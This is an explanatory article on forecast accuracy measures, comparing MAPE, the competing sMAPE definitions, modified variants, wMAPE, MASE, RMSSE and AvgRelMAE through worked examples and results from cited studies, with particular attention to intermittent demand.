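Errors near the upper bound are now penalised as heavily as errors near the lower bound. With bounds of 0 and 100, the penalty for a miss of 10 units is 0.80 when the actual is 10 or 90, but only 0.08 when it is 50. An actual at either bound would still cause a division by zero, so they also tested a loose version that moves each bound outwards by a tenth of the range. At the lower end, this is the usual fix of adding a constant to the denominator, though the constant is much larger than 10⁻⁷.

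They tested the losses on solar power, which drops to zero every night, by training a small neural network to forecast three days ahead.

| Network trained with | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.179 |
| MAAPE | 0.185 |
| Arctangent of the squared ratio | 0.123 |
| SMASPE, exact bounds | 0.109 |
| SMASPE, loose bounds | 0.107 |

The loose version had an error 42% lower than MAAPE's, and the network trained with MAAPE missed the daily peaks. But the network trained with squared error had a higher squared error (0.143) than the one trained with loose SMASPE (0.0925). This and its worsening results on the validation data suggest that the squared-error network overfitted the training data, so the comparison may reflect the training as much as the losses.

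Their other test used 6,000 series of weekly product sales from five shops and two standard statistical methods. With Holt-Winters smoothing, loose SMASPE and plain squared error gave nearly equal mean absolute errors, 232 and 231. MAAPE gave 81,200 and SMASPE with exact bounds gave 179,000, so some of those fits must have gone badly wrong. With ARIMA, loose SMASPE was the best by a wide margin. The results depend heavily on the bounds, and Vanegas Arias and colleagues say that the user has to choose these carefully. The limits are fairly clear for solar power, but a shop rarely knows the highest sales a product could reach.

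### Quantities without a true zero

Kolassa notes that percentages make sense only where ratios do. This rules out temperatures in Celsius, where zero is the freezing point of water. If the forecast is 11°C and the actual is 10°C, the APE is 10%. The same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 51.8°F and 50°F, which give an APE of 3.6%, and in kelvin the APE is 0.35%.

The best forecast also depends on the temperature scale. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 5°C and 15°C. The MAPE-optimal forecast is the square root of the lowest value times the highest, which is 8.7°C when calculated in Celsius. The same beliefs give the equivalent of 9.5°C when calculated in Fahrenheit and 9.96°C in kelvin. Shifting or standardising data before scoring has the same effect, because it moves zero to an arbitrary point and so changes every percentage error.

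## Symmetric MAPE

Another way to deal with small actuals is to put the forecast into the denominator as well. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual, so the penalty for one forecast is

|x − y| / ((x + y)/2) = 2|x − y| / (x + y)

If no actual or forecast is negative, sMAPE can't exceed 200%, however small the actuals. If every forecast for the shop that sold 100, 80, 120, 90 and 1 units is 10 units too high, its MAPE is 208% but its sMAPE is 41%. The week with one sale still accounts for 81% of the total, because a forecast of 11 for an actual of 1 has an error of 167%.

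### Competing definitions

At least four versions of the formula are in use, and they differ in how they treat negative numbers and whether they include the factor of two. Hyndman compared them on his blog, Hyndsight, and found that several of their inventors had misstated the range. The last two columns show the penalty for a negative forecast when the actual is 10.

| Version | Absolute error divided by | True range | Forecast −5 | Forecast −20 |
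|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (1985) | half of (x + y) | −∞ to ∞ | 600% | −600% |
| Flores (1986) | x + y | −∞ to ∞ | 300% | −300% |
| Makridakis (1993) | half of (x + y), ignoring its sign | 0 to ∞ | 600% | 600% |
| Chen and Yang (2004) | half the sum of the sizes of x and y | 0 to 200% | 200% | 200% |

Armstrong, who called his version the "adjusted MAPE", gave its range as 0 to 200. Flores claimed an upper bound of 100. The paper on the M3 forecasting competition used Armstrong's formula and gave its range as −200 to 200. Only Chen and Yang gave the correct range, in an unpublished working paper.

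A negative penalty makes no sense in a measure of error size. Armstrong's formula gives one to a forecast of −20 for a month with 10 sales, which lowers the method's average error. The Chen and Yang version avoids negative penalties, but it gives every forecast with the wrong sign the same 200% error, whether the forecast is −0.1 or −1,000.

When no forecast or actual is negative, the versions of symmetric MAPE from Armstrong, Makridakis, and Chen and Yang give the same value, and Flores's gives exactly half that value. The differences matter for the M3 results because some methods produced negative forecasts. Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 figures with any of the definitions.

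The halved version is still in use. Oracle's *sMAPE* page, which documents one of the company's forecasting products, leaves out the factor of two, as does *CAPTURe* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well AI models count partly hidden objects. *Ensemble Forecasting of Power Quality Parameters* (2026) instead uses the 200% scale and rates a score below 10% as good and one up to 25% as acceptable. A method that scored 16% on that scale would score 8% by Oracle's formula, so readers need to know which version produced an sMAPE to interpret it. For this reason, permetrics' *SMAPE*, part of a software library for evaluating models, offers four variants.

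### What is symmetric and what is not

Swapping the forecast and the actual value leaves sMAPE unchanged. A forecast of 10 for an actual value of 8 gives an sMAPE of 22.2%, and so does a forecast of 8 for an actual value of 10.

For a given actual, though, symmetric MAPE penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount, because the higher forecast makes the denominator larger. *Error measures* uses an actual of 10, for which forecasts of 9 and 11 both have an APE of 10% but have symmetric errors of 10.5% and 9.5%. Goodwin and Lawton object to this asymmetry, which grows with the size of the miss. For an actual of 100, a forecast of 50 has a symmetric error of 66.7%, while a forecast of 150 has one of only 40%.

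When the actual value is 100, forecasts of 50 and 200 both have an sMAPE of 66.7%. The penalty depends only on the ratio of forecast to actual, so sMAPE suits a forecaster who regards halving and doubling as equally bad. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi (2017), in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, think this is close to what Armstrong wanted when he objected that MAPE has an upper limit only for low forecasts. Under sMAPE, the penalty is 200% for a forecast of zero and approaches 200% as the forecast increases without limit.

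*Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes sMAPE as treating positive and negative errors equally, unlike other percentage measures. This is true when errors are measured as ratios of forecast to actual value, but not when they are measured in the units of the data.

### The best forecast under sMAPE

Raising the forecast by a small step d changes the penalty for an outcome y by

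d × 4y / (x + y)²

Raising the forecast increases the penalty if y is below the forecast and reduces it if y is above. Under MAPE the smallest outcomes have the most influence, whereas under sMAPE an outcome has the most influence when it is close to the forecast, and less when it is much smaller or larger.

For a fair die and a forecast of 3.5, the rolls of 1, 2 and 3 pull the MAPE-optimal forecast down about three times as hard as the rolls of 4, 5 and 6 pull it up. With sMAPE the upward pull is the stronger of the two, by about 11%. The expected values are:

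| Forecast | Expected sMAPE |
|---|---|
| 2 | 59.8% |
| 3 | 47.5% |
| 3.5 | 47.0% |
| 4 | 46.2% |
| 5 | 51.6% |

The best forecast is 4, above the mean, so the bias has changed direction. According to SAS, Kolassa and Martin's dice article included sMAPE as one of four proposed alternatives to the usual percentage error.

The upward bias is usually much smaller than the downward bias of MAPE. The next table compares the best forecasts for the distributions used earlier.

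| Outcome | Mean | Median | Best under MAPE | Best under sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 3.5 | 3 to 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Bakery orders | 38 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Any value from 50 to 150, equally likely | 100 | 100 | 86.6 | 100.5 |
| Gamma, shape 2 and scale 1 | 2 | 1.68 | 0.69 | 1.74 |
| Lognormal, median 100 and σ = 1 | 164.9 | 100 | 36.8 | 100 |

In all five cases the best forecast under sMAPE is at or near the median. For the lognormal it is exactly the median, because both the distribution and the penalty are symmetric in ratios. For example, a lognormal value is as likely to fall below half the median as to exceed double the median. Sales usually have a long right tail, so a forecaster who minimises sMAPE will still tend to forecast below the mean.

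The forecast that minimises expected sMAPE has no simple name. For a continuous outcome, it is the median of the distribution after each outcome y is weighted by y/(x + y)², where x is the forecast itself. Unlike MAPE's weight of 1/y, this weight changes with the forecast, so software has to search for the best x.

The search for the forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE can also go wrong. Suppose demand is either 8 or 12, with equal probability. Forecasts of 8 and 12 both have an expected sMAPE of 20%, while a forecast of 10 has 20.2%. An algorithm that improves the forecast in small steps will stop at whichever of the two it reaches first. If the probabilities are unequal, it may stop at the worse one, which can't happen with MAPE.

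### Whole-number forecasts

The same example illustrates a general rule. When only certain outcomes are possible, the best forecast under sMAPE is always one of them.

As the forecast rises from one possible outcome to the next, it moves away from the outcomes below, which increases the expected penalty, and towards the outcomes above, which reduces it. Both effects weaken along the way, but the first weakens faster. If they balance at some point, the expected penalty rises before that point and falls after it. The balance point is therefore a peak, and the lowest expected penalty between the two outcomes is at one of them.

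Unit sales are counts, so the forecast that minimises expected sMAPE is always a whole number. Kolassa (2026) lists this among the measure's shortcomings in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*. Absolute error is not much better, since for counts there is always a whole number among its best forecasts. But other forecasts can tie with it, as 3, 3.5 and 4 do for the die, while under sMAPE 3.5 is worse than 4. Of these measures, only squared error rewards an accurate forecast of the average, such as 2.25 units.

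### When the actual is zero

If nothing sells, the penalty for a positive forecast x is 2x/x, which is always 200%, whether the forecast is 1 or 1,000. *Error measures* calls this "not much better" than ignoring the periods without sales. For choosing between positive forecasts, the two approaches are equivalent, because the periods without sales add the same amount to each forecast's score.

The zeros matter only when comparing with a forecast of exactly zero. If the forecast and the actual are both zero, the penalty is 0/0, so the user needs a rule for that case. *Deep Learning in Multiple Multistep Time Series Prediction* (2017), which describes an entry to a contest scored by sMAPE, counts it as no error. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, requires an explicit rule and reports undefined cases instead of silently replacing them.

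Counting 0/0 as no error can make expected sMAPE jump when the forecast moves slightly above zero. If the product that sells 0, 1, 2 or 5 units sells nothing in 90% of periods, a forecast of zero has an expected sMAPE of 20%. A forecast of 0.01 has an expected sMAPE of 199.8%, although no planner would treat the two forecasts differently.

The point at which zero becomes the best forecast is easy to calculate. Let q be the probability of no sales, and let s be the expected penalty of the best positive forecast in the periods with sales, written as a number between 0 and 2. A forecast of zero costs 2(1 − q), and the best positive forecast costs 2q + (1 − q)s. Zero is therefore better when

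q > (2 − s) / (4 − s)

The right-hand side is never more than one half, which is the threshold for absolute error, so zero usually becomes the best forecast under sMAPE at a lower probability of zero demand. For this product, s is 0.53 and the threshold is 42%.

| Periods without sales | Mean | Median | Best under sMAPE | Best under MAPE, zeros dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.25 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
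| 45% | 1.55 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Zero forecasts can cause large errors when a planner adds up daily forecasts. Suppose a product's daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events, with a mean of 0.75. A forecast of 0 has an expected sMAPE of 105.5% and a forecast of 1 has 107.5%, so the best forecast by sMAPE is 0 every day. The monthly forecast is then also 0, although the product sells about 22 units a month on average. If the mean were 0.8, the best daily forecast would be 1 and the monthly forecast would be 30, against average sales of 24.

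The best forecast here depends on how the software handles 0/0, which arises on days when the forecast and the actual value are both zero. If it drops those days from the average, a forecast of zero scores 200% on every remaining day, so a forecast of 1 does better.

### Modified versions and the exchange in Foresight

Several people have tried to repair the behaviour near zero, and at least three of the repairs share the name msMAPE, for modified sMAPE. Chen and Yang added an extra term to the denominator, as Chen and colleagues report. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a different one, which Suilin introduced in 2017. With its usual settings, the penalty is

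2|x − y| / max(|x| + |y| + 0.1, 0.6)

When the forecast and the actual add up to 0.5 or less, the denominator stays at 0.6, and the measure becomes an absolute error divided by a constant. This removes the sudden jump, since a forecast of 0.01 for an actual of zero now gives an error of 3.3% instead of 200%. Larger forecasts change little. If nothing sells, the error is 198.0% for a forecast of 10 and 199.8% for a forecast of 100. For the product with average sales of 0.75 a day, the best forecast is still zero.

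Hewamalage and colleagues object that the right threshold depends on the data. A cutoff of 0.5 is tiny for a series that reaches 1,000 but large for one that stays between 0 and 1. They also criticise the measure for lacking a theoretical basis and for not corresponding to any standard summary, such as the mean or median. Researchers still use such variants. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) uses one, with a constant of 0.1, in place of the usual denominator because both of its datasets contain values close to zero.

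Foresight returned to the subject in 2025 with a special feature of three short articles. Hyndman opened it with the history of the competing definitions. Smyl (2025), in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE*, proposed a third msMAPE, intended to handle both intermittent series and series with large values, provided that no forecast or actual is negative. Kolassa (2025), in *Know Your Errors!*, commented on the proposal and called for simulations to find out how any error measure behaves in a variety of situations.

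Kolassa's advice is practical because an analyst can run a simulation without a theory of the measure. The analyst draws many outcomes from a distribution that resembles the company's sales, scores every candidate forecast on them, and sees which has the lowest average error. If the inventors of the various sMAPEs had done this with intermittent demand, they could hardly have missed that a forecast of zero scores best.

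### The case for keeping it

Kolassa's 2026 paper goes further than the reply to Smyl, concluding that sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that nobody should use it. The danger is clearest for intermittent demand, where sMAPE at first looks more suitable than MAPE. When all actuals are well above zero, MAPE is defined, so sMAPE seems unnecessary.

On strictly positive data, sMAPE avoids most of MAPE's pull towards low forecasts, and minimising it gives a forecast close to the median. But a forecaster who wants a forecast near the median can get the median itself by minimising absolute error.

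The best argument for sMAPE is that it is bounded. NeuroBench's *sMAPE* page gives this reason for using it in a benchmark where models predict chaotic functions. Some predictions diverge to infinity or stop being numbers, and the 200% limit still allows an average over many series. A fixed penalty for failure is reasonable there. Chen and colleagues likewise count resistance to outliers as an advantage. However, sMAPE hardly distinguishes bad forecasts from terrible ones. For an actual of 10, a forecast of 100 has an sMAPE of 164% and a forecast of 1,000 has an sMAPE of 196%.

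Another reason to use sMAPE is that percentages are familiar. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* keeps a percentage measure because stakeholders find percentages easy to interpret. An INSEAD working paper, *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, also preferred sMAPE, along with mean squared error, for reporting the results of a single method. But sMAPE's percentages differ from the ones people expect. Most managers would say that a forecast of 150 for sales of 100 was 50% too high, whereas its sMAPE is 40%.

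In *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen defend the symmetric MAPE formula by deriving it theoretically, and they use the derivation to explain why forecasters combine forecasts with a geometric mean. A derivation can show that the formula is a natural way to measure relative accuracy, but not that a company should want the forecasts that score well on it.

The heavier penalty on low forecasts is far too weak to help users for whom under-forecasting costs more than over-forecasting, though Hewamalage and colleagues mention that it may suit them. For the gamma distribution, it raises the best forecast only 0.06 above the median, while a shop that loses 9 on each missing unit and 1 on each leftover should order more than twice the median.

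Researchers still report sMAPE to compare new methods with published scores from the M3 and M4 competitions, which both used it, as *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* does. Hyndman considers this the only real reason to use the measure, and doesn't find it compelling even for M3. The forecasts submitted to M3 are available in the R package Mcomp, so anyone can rescore the old methods with a different measure.

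## Scaled errors and weighted percentage errors

MAPE and sMAPE divide each error by a number that depends on the actual value, which moves their best forecasts away from the median. A measure can remove the units without moving the best forecast if it divides by something that doesn't depend on any single actual value, such as average sales or the past errors of a simple method.

### Four measures and one example

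The weighted mean absolute percentage error (wMAPE, also called WAPE or the MAD/Mean ratio) is the total absolute error divided by total sales:

wMAPE = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ| / Σ yᵢ

This equals the MAE divided by the mean actual.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is the MAE divided by the average error that a naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value, would have made on the historical data. If the history has T observations,

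MASE = MAE / [ Σ |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| / (T − 1) ]

For seasonal data, the seasonal naive forecast replaces the naive one. With m periods in a cycle, the sum then contains the differences |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| and is divided by T − m.

The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) does the same with squared errors:

RMSSE = √( MSE / [ Σ (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)² / (T − 1) ] )

The relative MAE is a method's MAE divided by the MAE of a benchmark method, often the naive forecast, over the same test periods.

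Suppose a product sold 10, 12, 9 and 13 units in the last four months. A forecaster predicts 12 for each of the next two months, and actual sales are 10 and 16. The errors are 2 and 4 units, so the MAE is 3 and the MSE is 10. Over the sales history, the naive forecast would have missed by 2, 3 and 4 units, for an average absolute error of 3 and an average squared error of 9.67. In the two test months, it would have predicted 13 both times and missed by 3 both times.

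| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | (20% + 25%) / 2 | 22.5% |
| wMAPE | 6 / 26 | 23.1% |
| MASE | 3 / 3 | 1 |
| RMSSE | √(10 / 9.67) | 1.02 |
| Relative MAE | 3 / 3 | 1 |

The wMAPE is slightly higher than the MAPE because the month with the larger percentage error also had the larger sales. *Advantages of the MAD/Mean ratio over the MAPE* (Kolassa and Schütz, 2007) explains the measure as an average of the percentage errors, weighted by each month's share of total sales, here 10/26 and 16/26. The weight cancels the division by that month's sales, so a miss of one unit counts the same in every month. The wMAPE also stays defined when some months have no sales, as long as the total isn't zero.

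MASE depends heavily on the benchmark. If odd and even months were different seasons, the seasonal naive forecast would have missed by only one unit each time on this history, and the same two forecasts would have a MASE of 3.

### Three series that broke the other measures

Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE in 2006, using the three series mentioned earlier to show why other measures fail. On each series they compared four simple methods: the historical mean, the naive forecast, simple exponential smoothing and Holt's method, which adds a trend. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* reports that each series caused different problems.

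| Series | Feature that causes trouble |
|---|---|
| N0472, from the M3 forecasting competition | The same value occurs several times in a row |
| Monthly log returns on Walt Disney shares | Exact zeros and negative values |
| Monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers | Exact zeros |

The zeros made MAPE infinite or undefined, and the negative returns made some sMAPE values negative. The repeated values in N0472 are not a problem for MAPE, but they are for measures that divide each error by the naive forecast's error in the same period. When a value repeats, the naive forecast has no error, so the divisor is zero.

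MASE avoids these problems by averaging the naive forecast's errors over the whole history before dividing. One repeated value or one month without sales then makes little difference. The divisor is zero only if every historical value is the same. Hyndman and Koehler called MASE the best available measure and proposed that scaled errors become the standard.

Dividing each error by the naive forecast's error in the same period has a further drawback, the same one that makes zero the best forecast under MAPE for some distributions. Suppose the last value was 13 and the next one could fall anywhere around it. The naive forecast always has a relative error of 1. Any other forecast has an infinite expected relative error, because the actual value may land arbitrarily close to 13 and make the divisor tiny. Even a forecaster with excellent information about the next value would therefore minimise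 the expected relative error by repeating 13.

### What scaling leaves unchanged

The MASE of a series is its MAE divided by a constant calculated from the series' history. Dividing by a constant doesn't change the best forecast, which is the median under MASE and the mean under RMSSE. The bakery should therefore forecast 20 orders under MASE and 38 under RMSSE.

The wMAPE is a less tidy case, because its divisor includes the actuals themselves. This doesn't matter when an analyst compares methods on one set of data, since every method has the same total sales in the denominator and the ranking is the same as under MAE. It does matter if the analyst calculates a separate wMAPE for each product or each month and then averages them. In the extreme case, the wMAPE of a single forecast is just its APE. For the gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1, which has a median of 1.68, the best forecast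 rises with the number of periods in each wMAPE:

| Periods in each wMAPE | Best forecast for the average wMAPE |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.21 |
| 12 | 1.61 |
| Very many | 1.68 |

A similar effect occurs when RMSSE is computed for a single period. Squaring one error and then taking the root gives back the absolute error, so the average of these RMSSEs over many products is minimised by forecasting each product's median instead of its mean. Averaging the scaled squared errors over products before taking the root avoids this.

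wMAPE and MASE are multiples of the MAE, so minimising them gives biased forecasts whenever the distribution is skewed, as Kolassa (2016) warns in *Assessing predictive count data distributions*. Sales of slow-moving products nearly always have skewed distributions. Kolassa and Schütz listed the absence of bias in method selection among the advantages of wMAPE over MAPE, but although the bias is certainly smaller with wMAPE, it is not absent.

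### Why a forecast of zero scores well

*Error measures* uses three products whose daily sales follow Poisson distributions with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6. The median is zero for all three, so a forecast of zero has the lowest expected MAE. The next table compares this forecast with forecasting the mean, assuming a long sales history.

| Mean daily sales | Days without sales | MASE, forecast of zero | MASE, forecast of the mean | RMSSE, forecast of zero | RMSSE, forecast of the mean |
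|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 55% | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The zero forecast has the lowest MASE for every product, by the widest margin for the slowest-selling one. The mean has the lowest RMSSE for every product, although the two forecasts are almost level for the slowest-selling one. The wMAPE of a zero forecast is exactly 100%, because its total error equals total sales. Forecasting the mean gives a higher wMAPE, at 190%, 148% and 110%.

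When more than half of periods have no sales, a forecast of zero minimises the MAE however large the occasional sales are, as the forecaster Steve Morlidge points out in *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting*. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) simulates a product that sells about 30 units at a time but sells nothing in roughly 60% of periods. Over 50 test periods, a forecast of zero had an MAE of 12.4, against 15.4 for the historical average. The historical average had the lower MSE, at 265 against 418.

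Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013), in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, found the same with real forecasting methods in place of a fixed average. They simulated 100,000 periods of demand and compared three forecasters. One used simple exponential smoothing. Another used a variant of Croston's method, which is popular for spare parts and forecasts the size of each order and the gap between orders separately. The last always forecast zero. These are the results for a product with irregular order sizes that sells in one period out of five:

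| Forecaster | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.77 | 7.36 |
| Croston variant | 1.23 | 6.83 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.26 | 7.10 |

The zero forecast had the lowest MAE in three of the four basic settings, and in the fourth the three forecasters had nearly equal MAEs. The zero forecast had the highest MSE in all four.

As a remedy, Prestwich and colleagues propose comparing each forecast with the mean of the demand process instead of the actual demand. This is easy in a simulation, but with real sales the analyst has to estimate the mean first, for example with a moving average, and the score then depends on that estimate. Their test of a good measure is also open to dispute. They assume that Croston's method is better than exponential smoothing, which in turn is better than forecasting zero, and reject any measure that gives a different ranking. When they simulated demand that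 came in streaks, exponential smoothing had the lowest MSE, and they counted this as a failure of the MSE. But in that simulation a sale in one period made a sale in the next more likely (70% instead of 50%), and exponential smoothing reacts to recent sales, so its forecasts probably were better.

A scaled squared error is therefore safer for intermittent demand, and Kolassa recommends one for comparing products that sell at different rates. He also advises anyone who must report an MAE, MAPE, wMAPE or MASE to report the bias next to it. A forecast of zero for a product that sells 0.3 units a day has a bias of −0.3, which shows that the forecast is too low on average.

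Even the correct mean isn't enough for a shop to decide how much stock to hold. Kolassa compares two distributions of daily sales that both have a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0. The chance of selling more than three units is 0.08% in one and 2.6% in the other.

### Pooling many products

Companies often report one wMAPE for their whole product range, dividing the sum of the absolute errors by total sales. Products with high sales then dominate the result, as they do in the MAE.

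The effect can hide a loss of accuracy on most products. Suppose a company sells 10,000 units a month of one product and 10 units each of 99 others. Its current method misses by 10% on the big product and by 40% on each small one, so the wMAPE is 12.7%. A new method misses by 9% and 48%. The wMAPE falls to 12.5%, even though the errors on 99 of the 100 products have grown by a fifth.

That may be right for a company that cares about total volume, but it is wrong for a supplier of spare parts, whose customers need the obscure part as much as the common one. The analyst can also choose other weights, and *Error measures* mentions a product's cost or margin. Weights in money also put all products in the same unit, which a pooled wMAPE needs to make sense. With volume weights, switching one product's records from kilograms to grams makes its weight a thousand times larger.

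Averaging MASE over products gives each product equal weight when all have the same number of forecasts. Products with high sales no longer dominate the average, but products with an unusually small divisor can.

### Problems with the scale

The MASE depends on the history as well as the forecasts. If the product in the worked example had sold 12, 12, 12 and 13 units in the first four months, the naive errors would have been 0, 0 and 1, and the MASE of the same two forecasts would be 9 instead of 1, while the wMAPE would still be 23.1%. Many users will find the change in MASE hard to accept, because the forecasts and outcomes are the same in both cases.

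One unusual month can have the opposite effect. Suppose a customer placed a bulk order and the history is 10, 12, 100, 9, 13. The average naive error jumps to 46.25, and the MASE falls to 0.06. Later forecasts for this product will look very accurate until the analyst removes the bulk order.

The divisor can be zero for slow-selling products. A product with average sales of 0.05 a day has a 22% chance of selling nothing in its first 30 days, and its MASE is then undefined. A longer history usually solves this, but new products don't have one.

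The scale can also go out of date, which is the main weakness of dividing by average past sales, as one version of wMAPE does. Hewamalage and colleagues complain that some researchers who invent new measures don't seem to realise that dividing by a series' mean fails when the series has a strong trend. R-bloggers defends MASE on this point because changes from one period to the next are usually much more stable than the level. If a product's sales rise by 10 units every month, the naive error stays at 10 however high sales go. But when sales grow by 10% a month, the monthly changes grow too, and a divisor calculated from the early years is too small.

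Relative MAE avoids both the outdated scale and the unusual past month, because the benchmark faces the same test periods as the method. It is also easier to interpret. A relative MAE of 0.96 means an error 4% lower than the benchmark's, whereas a MASE of 1.3 may mean nothing to a practitioner, according to R-bloggers. However, relative MAE does not show how good the benchmark was. The naive forecast is also a poor benchmark for intermittent demand, and R-bloggers suggests using the historical average instead.

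A common mistake is to calculate the MASE divisor from the test periods instead of the history. In the worked example, the one-step naive forecasts for the test months are 13 and 10, which miss by 3 and 6 units. Dividing by the average miss of 4.5 gives 0.67 instead of 1. According to *Error measures*, the result is still defensible, but it isn't the MASE used in the literature, and a company should not compare the two. The mistake doesn't change how methods rank on one series, but it can change their ranking across several series because it changes the weight of each series.

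Many readers also miss that a method can have a MASE above 1 and still match or beat the naive forecast. The divisor comes from forecasts one step ahead, while the forecasts in the numerator often look much further. *Error measures* cites results of 1.38 for monthly data, 1.43 for quarterly data and 2.28 for yearly data from competitive methods. In a random walk, each change is independent of the past, so no method can beat the naive forecast except by luck. The naive forecast's typical error still grows with the square root of the horizon, and its MASE over the next 12 months averages about 2.4.

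### Averaging ratios

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, object to the way MASE combines products. They show that it is an arithmetic mean of ratios, each product's MAE divided by the MAE of its naive forecast. Suppose a method halves the benchmark's error on one product and doubles it on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which suggests that the benchmark is better. Davydenko and Fildes regard the result as a draw and use the geometric mean, which is √(0.5 × 2) = 1. Their measure, the average relative MAE or AvgRelMAE, is

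AvgRelMAE = (r₁^n₁ × r₂^n₂ × … )^(1 / (n₁ + n₂ + … ))

where rᵢ is the relative MAE of product i and nᵢ is the number of forecasts for it.

The test used 412 household and personal care products from a European manufacturer, whose staff had changed 4,779 of the computer's monthly forecasts. Some error measures showed that the changes had improved the forecasts, while others did not.

| Measure | Computer's forecast | After staff changed it |
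|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Median APE | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| MAE divided by mean sales, averaged | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The staff's changes made the forecasts considerably worse on MAPE but reduced the error by 10% on average on AvgRelMAE. Most of this conflict comes from cases where the staff raised the forecast. These changes helped most in months with high demand and did the most damage in months with low demand, which MAPE weights more heavily. For the raised forecasts, MAPE rose from 38.9% to 61.5%, while the error fell by 4% on AvgRelMAE.

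The disagreement is a good reason to distrust MAPE here, but the geometric mean isn't automatically right either. In the example with ratios of 0.5 and 2, suppose the benchmark misses by 10 units on average for both products. The method then misses by 5 and 20, so the combined error rises from 20 to 25 units, a factor of 1.25, which is the arithmetic mean of the ratios. A company whose costs are proportional to scaled errors should therefore prefer the arithmetic mean, while a researcher who wants to know whether a method typically improves on a benchmark should prefer the geometric mean.

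The geometric mean protects against outliers. Some products in the data had short histories and a very small naive error, so a few ratios were enormous and distorted the MASE. But the geometric mean breaks down if a method or the benchmark has no error on some product. For example, a single ratio of zero makes the whole average zero. R-bloggers considers this rare outside intermittent demand and suggests investigating such products and probably removing them.

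AvgRelMAE also needs several forecasts per product. With only one, it becomes a geometric mean of individual errors, which can favour a method that is usually close but occasionally far off. Davydenko and Fildes simulated two methods whose errors had the same variance, one with rare large misses and one without. The method with the large misses scored 31% better on the geometric measure. They found that this distortion was negligible with more than four forecasts per product.

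### The statistical case for MASE

Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, defends MASE on different grounds. When one method has a lower average error than another, the difference may be luck. Forecasters often check this with the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference in loss by its standard error. If the methods are equally accurate, the result should follow a standard normal distribution, but only if the losses have a finite mean and variance.

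Absolute and squared errors usually meet this condition, and dividing all the errors by one number doesn't affect it. Percentage errors and errors relative to the naive forecast in each period can violate it, because their divisors can be arbitrarily close to zero. Franses simulated two equally good models 10,000 times, with 1,000 forecasts each time. The test statistic followed the normal distribution for squared, absolute and scaled errors, but was far from normal for the symmetric MAPE, MAPE and relative errors.

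The simulation was a difficult case for percentage errors because the actuals averaged zero and were negative half the time. Percentage errors would cause much less trouble on sales that stay well above zero. Within one series, the scale cancels out of the test, so MASE and MAE give exactly the same result. Franses's argument is therefore a good reason to avoid MAPE when actuals are near zero, but not a reason to prefer MASE over plain MAE.

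### Scale-free does not mean equally hard

A scale-free measure lets an analyst put a slow-selling product and a fast-selling one in the same table, but the same score may not mean the same thing for both. According to *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?*, bias is avoidable in principle, but some of the error is not, because demand always has a random element. It is much larger, relative to sales, for slow-selling products.

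In *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022) built a forecast that was equally good for every product. They took 853,720 daily sales figures from the M5 forecasting competition and worked backwards to selling rates, so that the sales behaved like random draws from Poisson distributions with those rates. Any difference in scores between departments therefore comes from how fast the products sell.

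| Department | Mean daily sales | MAE | wMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foods 3 | 2.45 | 0.90 | 36.8% |
| Household 1 | 1.49 | 0.74 | 49.6% |
| Hobbies 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 76.6% |

A manager would send the data scientists to work on food after looking at the MAE, or on hobbies after looking at the wMAPE. Either choice would be a mistake, because neither department has a problem. Tichy and colleagues call this mistake the "naïve scaling trap".

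The lowest scores that anyone can expect for Poisson demand with a constant mean are easy to calculate:

| Mean daily sales | Lowest MAE | Lowest wMAPE | Lowest MASE | Lowest RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 100% | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 74% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 25% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 7.97 | 8% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

So a wMAPE of 74% is the best achievable for a product that sells one unit a day, while 20% would be poor for one that sells 100. Tichy and colleagues argue that all scale-free measures have this defect. The table suggests that the defect is severe for wMAPE, mild for MASE and absent for RMSSE, as long as the selling rate is constant.

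Real selling rates change, which removes the scaled errors' advantage. Suppose a product's daily mean alternates between 2 and 18, and the forecaster knows this. The naive forecast does so badly on this series that the lowest possible RMSSE is about 0.19, compared with 0.71 for a product with a steady mean of 10. The steady product's forecaster may be just as skilled but has no predictable swings to exploit. The seasonal version of the scale fixes this example, but not the case of a product whose swings come from promotions at irregular dates.

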